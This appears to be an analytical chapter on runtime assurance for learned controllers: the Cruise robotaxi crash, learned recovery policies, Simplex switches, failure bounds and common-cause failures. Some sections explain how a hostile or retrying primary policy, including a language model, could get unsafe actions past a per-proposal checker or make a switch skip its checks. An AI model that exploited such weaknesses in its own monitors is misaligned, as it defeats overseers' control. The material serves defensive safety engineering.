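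Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the accident with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their findings into one timeline, of which these are the main events:

| Time relative to the robotaxi's impact | Event |
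|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
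| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in the lane about 6.5 m from the point of impact. Braking after that moment but before the actual command might still have reduced her injuries, but a definition based only on whether a collision occurs doesn't count that benefit. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

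Recovery was still possible a few seconds earlier. The software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it checked only whether their paths would conflict with the robotaxi's, not whether they might collide with each other. An event missing from the model, such as this collision, can move a system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which it did because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. At a lower speed, it would have had more room to stop.

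Once the robotaxi had stopped on top of her, it still had a safe option, which was not to move. The software could respond to a collision with either an emergency stop or a stop in the outermost lane. It selected the outermost lane, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent concluded that the root cause was the collision detection system misclassifying a frontal collision as a side collision, which triggered the pull-over. According to a passage of Exponent's analysis quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact, so the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

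The software also misjudged the robotaxi's position. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had no need to pull over. But the digital map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, and the software kept searching for a place to stop. Exponent called this a contributing factor.

The software intermittently failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle the same way. Exponent also found no hardware or software component that failed to work as designed. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a glancing blow with nobody underneath the car. A smoother or better-tested pull-over would not have helped her.

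The two situations were distinguishable. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Cruise's remote operators, who were connected within five seconds of the impact, could see and hear what had happened. The bound of Wan and colleagues depends on all the information the sensors provide, which here was much more than the collision detection system used.

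Staying still would also have given those operators time to look. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance was justified even though waiting blocks traffic. He suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in the road had led the designers to favour moving quickly. He recommends that no car move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

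The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not objectively minimal. A proof that a stopped car in the outermost lane is safe would not have covered the 20 feet of driving on the way there.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that the car might pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary, for instance if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise says it has updated the software to address this. Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible. The finding about the side collision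 is unflattering to Cruise, so such a bias gives little reason to doubt it.

The dragging might have gone on for up to 100 feet. It ended because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Like the ModelPlex test, this check detected motion that didn't match expectations, and it worked without any representation of a person under the car. The check triggered four seconds after the pull-over began, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

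## Does a learned recovery policy only move the trust problem elsewhere?

Engineers add a recovery policy to a learned primary policy because they don't trust the primary policy. If the recovery policy is learned too, the arrangement invites an objection:

1. Engineers do not trust the primary policy, because it is learned.
2. The recovery policy is also learned, so they should not trust it either.
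3. A policy that they do not trust needs a backup.
4. The recovery policy therefore needs a backup. If that backup is learned, it needs one as well, and so on without end.

The chain of backup policies can end only with one that isn't learned. But engineers who have such a policy could put it directly behind the primary policy.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) makes a similar argument about redundancy in aircraft. If an airliner's engine fails, another system must detect the failure, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder. Downer argues that manufacturers cannot back up this managing system, because the backup would need its own managing system, leading to an "infinite regress". The managing system corresponds to the switch, not to a learned recovery policy. The worry about switches is well founded, as *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) reports that defects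 in the logic for managing redundant parts caused most of the problems in flight tests of an experimental F-16.

According to Downer, engineers hope to make the managing system simpler than the parts it manages, or they leave its job to a pilot. Sometimes regulators don't class the system as safety-critical, so nobody has to prove its reliability. Downer considers the reasoning behind all three practices fragile.

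The objection's weakest step is the claim that engineers distrust the primary policy because it is learned. Some do, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats learned components as untrustworthy by definition, which is sensible when the backup is conventional. But a learned policy that has handled 3,000 representative takeovers without a failure has better evidence behind it than an untested hand-written one. The primary policy lacks evidence that it is reliable enough, and a learned recovery policy can have that evidence.

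### A narrower task

A car's primary policy has to drive through traffic, while its recovery policy may only have to stop the car. The recovery policy can also be much less reliable than the whole system needs to be. Suppose the system is allowed one violation per 100,000 missions, and engineers have established from a few thousand missions that the primary policy gets into danger at most once per 1,000. The recovery policy is then allowed to fail in one of every 100 takeovers. Engineers could support that figure with about 300 trials without a failure, if the trials start from representative takeover states. They would need about 300,000 missions without a violation to show that the primary policy meets the target alone.

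This calculation leaves out dangers that the switch misses. It does not assume that the two policies fail independently, because the trials measure how often the recovery policy fails after the primary policy has got into trouble. It also shows that the chain of backups can end once the remaining risk is no higher than the target.

However, a narrower task can be harder. The policies in the *RoboRecover* experiment did much worse once a task had gone off course. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, requires the fallback to have more control authority than the policy it replaces, arguing that the fallback otherwise cannot undo what that policy did.

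This seems too strict as a general rule. The student pilot in the F-16 had been turning at nearly 9 g, and the manoeuvre that saved him pulls only 5 g. It worked because the switch acted while there was still enough height. But authority sets a limit that training cannot remove. The balancing robot's tilt grows by 20% per step, so at 3 degrees the motor has to remove at least 0.6 degrees per step to stop the tilt from growing. A motor that could remove only 0.4 degrees per step could not keep the robot from falling at any tilt above 2 degrees, whichever policy controlled it.

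### Checking the plan instead of the policy

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Sha's sorting program needs only one pass to confirm that a list is in order. Black-Box Simplex likewise checks recovery plans, so a bad learned recovery policy makes the system less useful but not unsafe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several methods of this kind, including model predictive shielding and the gatekeeper method. In these methods, the chain of learned policies ends at a checker that engineers can write and verify by conventional means.

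A learned policy in the middle of the chain can still be useful. In Bastani's experiment, such a policy let the cart travel further without reducing safety.

Unlike a checker for a sorted list, which needs only the list, a checker for a driving plan needs a model of the car and the road. If that model is learned, engineers have to trust it. The safety proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, for example, relies on the learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

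Checking a recovery policy in the same simulator used to train it makes the trust problem worse, because training rewards any manoeuvre that works in the simulator, including one that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulator overstates how well tyres grip in a sharp turn, the recovery policy may learn to swerve at the last moment. A checker with the same tyre model would approve every swerve, but one with a cautious grip limit measured on real roads would reject the worst of them.

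Checking plans therefore helps most where the physics is simple enough to measure. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes on a test track, but nobody has an equally reliable model of a pile of blocks seen through a camera.

### Safety that does not depend on the primary policy

Even if trust does move to the recovery policy, the move may be worthwhile, because developers may retrain a primary policy every month and leave the recovery policy unchanged for years. A safety argument that does not depend on the primary policy would still hold after each update. Wan and colleagues prove when such an argument is valid, in the same draft paper that contains the limit on switches that cannot distinguish two states.

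In their design, the switch computes a set of allowed actions before each decision. An action is viable if it causes no violation and leaves the recovery policy able to take over. The set is sound if it contains only viable actions. The first part of their Theorem 1 concerns the worst possible primary policy, one that knows the true state and the contents of the set. The probability that this policy gets a nonviable action carried out equals the probability that the set is unsound, because the policy picks a nonviable action whenever the set contains one and can only take actions in the set.

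The theorem requires a no-bypass rule. The system carries out the primary policy's action only if that action is in the set, and otherwise engages the recovery policy. The primary policy must have no other way to control the motors or brakes, and it must not be able to make the switch skip a check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a switch that skips certification whenever the primary policy reports high confidence, which a bad policy could report every time.

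The second part of the theorem covers a whole mission. The probability of a violation is at most the sum, over all steps, of the limits on the probability that the set is unsound, plus a term η for the risk that remains in everything engineers certified in advance. For a switch that has to estimate the state from imperfect measurements, a further result divides up the first part of the risk:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ ε*ₜ* + η.

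The terms have these meanings:

- Γ is a limit on the probability that the true state is ever outside the range of states that the switch considers possible.
- ε*ₜ* is a limit on the probability that, at step *t*, the switch allows an action that is not viable in every state in that range.
- η includes the risk that the recovery policy fails even though the switch has done its job.

If the switch uses a fixed calculation that allows only actions viable throughout the range, every ε*ₜ* is zero and the bound is Γ + η. The distance rule for the braking car could work this way, with the limits on sensor error setting the range. The bound doesn't depend on the primary policy, so a bad policy, even a hostile one swapped in halfway through the mission, causes more takeovers but doesn't change the bound.

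### Why a switch should not test proposals one at a time

Many systems instead test each proposed action separately, for example with a learned critic. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions. A planner or language model whose proposal fails the test will usually make another. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through after *k* tries is

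1 − 0.95*ᵏ*.

This is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Nobody has to intend any harm, since retrying is enough.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, the probability reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A critic that judges similar actions from the same camera image probably falls between these extremes, but engineers would have to show where it falls.

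A switch that fixes its set of allowed actions in advance avoids the problem. The probability that the set contains an unsafe action is then the same whether the primary policy makes 50 proposals or 5,000.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety software report which constraints a proposal broke and request another from the primary policy. This can prevent unnecessary emergency stops. The proof that this exchange is safe assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action. If each check independently had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe action, a second unsafe proposal would raise the chance that one gets through from 5% to almost 10%.

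The same effect can occur inside a learned recovery policy. The planning version of Recovery RL compares many action sequences and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. The more sequences it compares, the more likely it is to find one whose risk the critic badly underestimates.

### What the theorem assumes about the recovery policy

The theorem assumes the recovery policy's reliability as part of η and provides no way to establish it. This assumption is also stricter than it looks, because η has to hold for every possible primary policy.

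The recovery policy from the discussion of testing failed in only 1 in 2,000 trials because few of the trials were hard. It fails in 5% of hard takeovers, and a hostile primary policy could make every takeover hard. Ten takeovers in one mission would then have a 40% chance of at least one failure, if the failures are independent. Engineers who set η from the test result would be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

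The value of η must therefore come from a guarantee that covers every state in which the switch might hand over control, such as a verified region or a check of each plan. An average failure rate from testing is not enough. If engineers have only test results for a learned recovery policy, they must retest it whenever a new primary policy might change the takeover states, which is much of the work the theorem was supposed to save.

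With a strong enough guarantee, engineers need one safety argument instead of 61 if the primary policy gets 60 monthly updates while the switch and the recovery policy stay the same. They still have to trust the recovery policy, but they can concentrate their effort on something that stays fixed.

### A backup that is only almost perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a "possibly perfect" backup also needs no claim about how two policies fail together, but it gives no reason to trust a backup that is known to fail occasionally. This rules out most learned policies. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to almost perfect, or "quasi-perfect", backups.

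A backup B is quasi-perfect if it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands, where ε is a very small number that the assessors choose. (It is unrelated to the ε*ₜ* of Wan and colleagues.) For a nuclear reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 1 in 10,000 would give a 99% chance of no failure at all. Let pA be the probability that the main system A fails on a demand, and let pB now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Then

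P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

If B is quasi-perfect, the system can fail only when B does, which happens on at most a fraction ε of demands. If B is not quasi-perfect, the proof again assumes that B fails whenever A does. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

If pA is 1 in 100,000, pB is 1 in 100 and ε is 1 in 10 million, the bound is about 2 in 10 million, twice what it would be for a possibly perfect backup. Further work on B can lower the bound by reducing pB, but not below ε. As with the original bound, assessors can add up their doubts about pA and pB, so 95% confidence in each figure gives at least 90% confidence in the bound.

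The bound is useful only if ε is much smaller than pA, because it must hold even for a backup like program 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which failed on every case where program 8 failed. If the main system and a learned backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, the bound therefore can't show that adding the backup reduces failures. To prove a total failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with this bound, engineers would need at least 300,000 failure-free tests of the backup on ordinary demands. The 300 trials in the earlier example provide more evidence per trial because they start from takeover states.

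Almost perfect backups do have one large advantage, which is that testing can provide evidence for them. Zhao and colleagues work through an example, loosely based on Knight and Leveson's programs, with ε set at 1 in a million:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the probability that B is not perfect | Upper bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
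| 100,000 | 76% | 74% |
| 10 million | 76% | 0.01% |

A program that fails once in a million demands would almost certainly fail at least once in ten million tests, but one that fails once in a billion probably would not, so passing the tests cannot establish that a program is perfect.

This method may not help with learned policies, because it assumes that B had at least a 22% chance of being truly perfect before the tests began. Zhao and colleagues point out that their calculation needs some belief in true perfection. Without it, the worst case consistent with the assessors' beliefs is a failure rate just above ε, which tests can hardly distinguish from one just below. Assessors would struggle to defend a 22% chance that a neural network steering by camera never fails. Those who cannot defend it could still use the bound, but they would need other evidence for pB.

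### Causes that make backups fail together

Suppose engineers accept the objection and add a whole series of learned backups. Each one fails 10% of the time. Half of those failures come from a shared cause, which occurs 5% of the time and makes every backup fail. When the shared cause is absent, the backups fail independently, each with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The probability that *n* backups all fail is then

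0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)*ⁿ*.

| Number of backups | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

When one backup has failed, the next fails 53% of the time. Adding more backups can't bring the chance that they all fail below 5%, because the shared cause occurs that often. Halving how often it occurs helps more than adding backups. If it occurs 2.5% of the time and each backup still fails 10% of the time overall, two backups fail together in about 3.1% of cases.

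Identical software can make a system and its backup fail together. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight after its two identical guidance computers shut down within milliseconds of each other. Downer explains that the software had produced a number too big for either computer to handle.

Bad sensor data can affect different programs too. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers were supposed to filter out such spikes, but one pattern got through, and the computers pushed the nose down as they would to prevent a stall. In effect, a sensor fault caused a recovery policy to take over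 unnecessarily. Another recovery policy that relied on the same filtered data could have made the same mistake.

One remedy is to give the recovery policy different information. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes robots that normally rely on learned perception. When a monitor detects that the perception has become unreliable, a fallback policy takes over and uses only the measurements that are still reliable. It steers the robot towards states where it can remain safely without knowing its full state. For example, a flying robot that has landed can stay safe by doing nothing. The normal controller must also keep the robot in states from which the fallback will work. The design still depends on the monitor detecting the failure, and on engineers knowing in advance which measurements will remain reliable.

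An error in the simulator can affect every part of the system at once. If the simulator overstates how hard the car can brake, the primary policy may learn to approach obstacles too fast, the switch will trigger too late, and the recovery policy will rely on braking that isn't available. No number of simulated takeovers would reveal the error. Testing the recovery policy in a second simulator helps only if that simulator's braking figure comes from a different source.

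Policies and critics trained on the same data can also share its gaps. If none of the recordings show a person lying in the road, the primary policy, the safety critic and the recovery policy may all fail to respond to one. The shared critic in Recovery RL increases this risk.

Butler thinks experiments have discredited the practice of writing different code for the same specification, but he reports that most experts do favour a backup that works in a fundamentally different way. The Space Shuttle had four main flight computers and a fifth with different software that could do just enough to bring the crew home. Butler warns against letting such a backup take control automatically, because a fault in the backup could trigger the switch. The astronauts therefore had to decide when to switch, and quickly enough for the backup to help. They had never needed it when Butler wrote in 2008.

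In real systems nobody knows the 5% in the example. Engineers can estimate the shared causes they have thought of, but in June 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. Downer reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. (The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud.)

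### Keeping the recovery software separate

Engineers can remove some shared causes of failure by isolating the recovery policy's software. Nesti and colleagues run the learned controller under Linux and the safety functions under a simpler operating system with predictable timing. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer's hardware between operating systems, reserves memory and processing capacity for the safety functions, so they can keep running if the learned controller crashes, runs late or is attacked.

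The safety side also handles the sensors and actuators, so commands from the learned controller have to pass through it. This is one way to implement the no-bypass rule of Wan and colleagues.

Both sides run on a single chip. Butler's standard for containing faults requires physical separation, electrical isolation and independent power supplies, so that a power failure cannot stop everything. Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because separate computers can be too large or heavy for a small robot, or use too much power. Their design protects against many software faults, but not against a failure of the chip itself.

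Their design uses a conventional controller as the backup. A learned backup would raise a practical version of the original objection. The primary policy is isolated partly because neural networks usually run on large software packages with unpredictable timing and many possible security holes, and a learned recovery policy could bring those packages onto the safety side. A small network can avoid this because it amounts to a fixed sequence of simple calculations that engineers can write as ordinary code. A large network that processes camera images would be much harder to convert and check.

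Isolation also weakens if the safety software uses results from the learned software. Safety standards generally forbid this, but Bansal and colleagues prove that some exceptions preserve the original guarantee. In their simulated car, a learned obstacle detector is backed up by a simple lidar detector, which provably finds obstacles above a minimum height that varies with distance. The safety software may also use a learned lane detector, so that it doesn't brake hard for an obstacle in another lane. This is allowed because the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other. The safety software may not use a component that the learned obstacle detector depends on, since a single fault in that component could make both the detector and its backup fail.

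The guarantee applies only when the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the safety software may place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake hard enough. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this extra risk. It may be larger than the word "independent" suggests, because their definition allows both functions to use the same inputs, and in their main experiment a single learned model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. They also assume that the sensors never fail, so the proof doesn't cover faults like the one near Learmonth.
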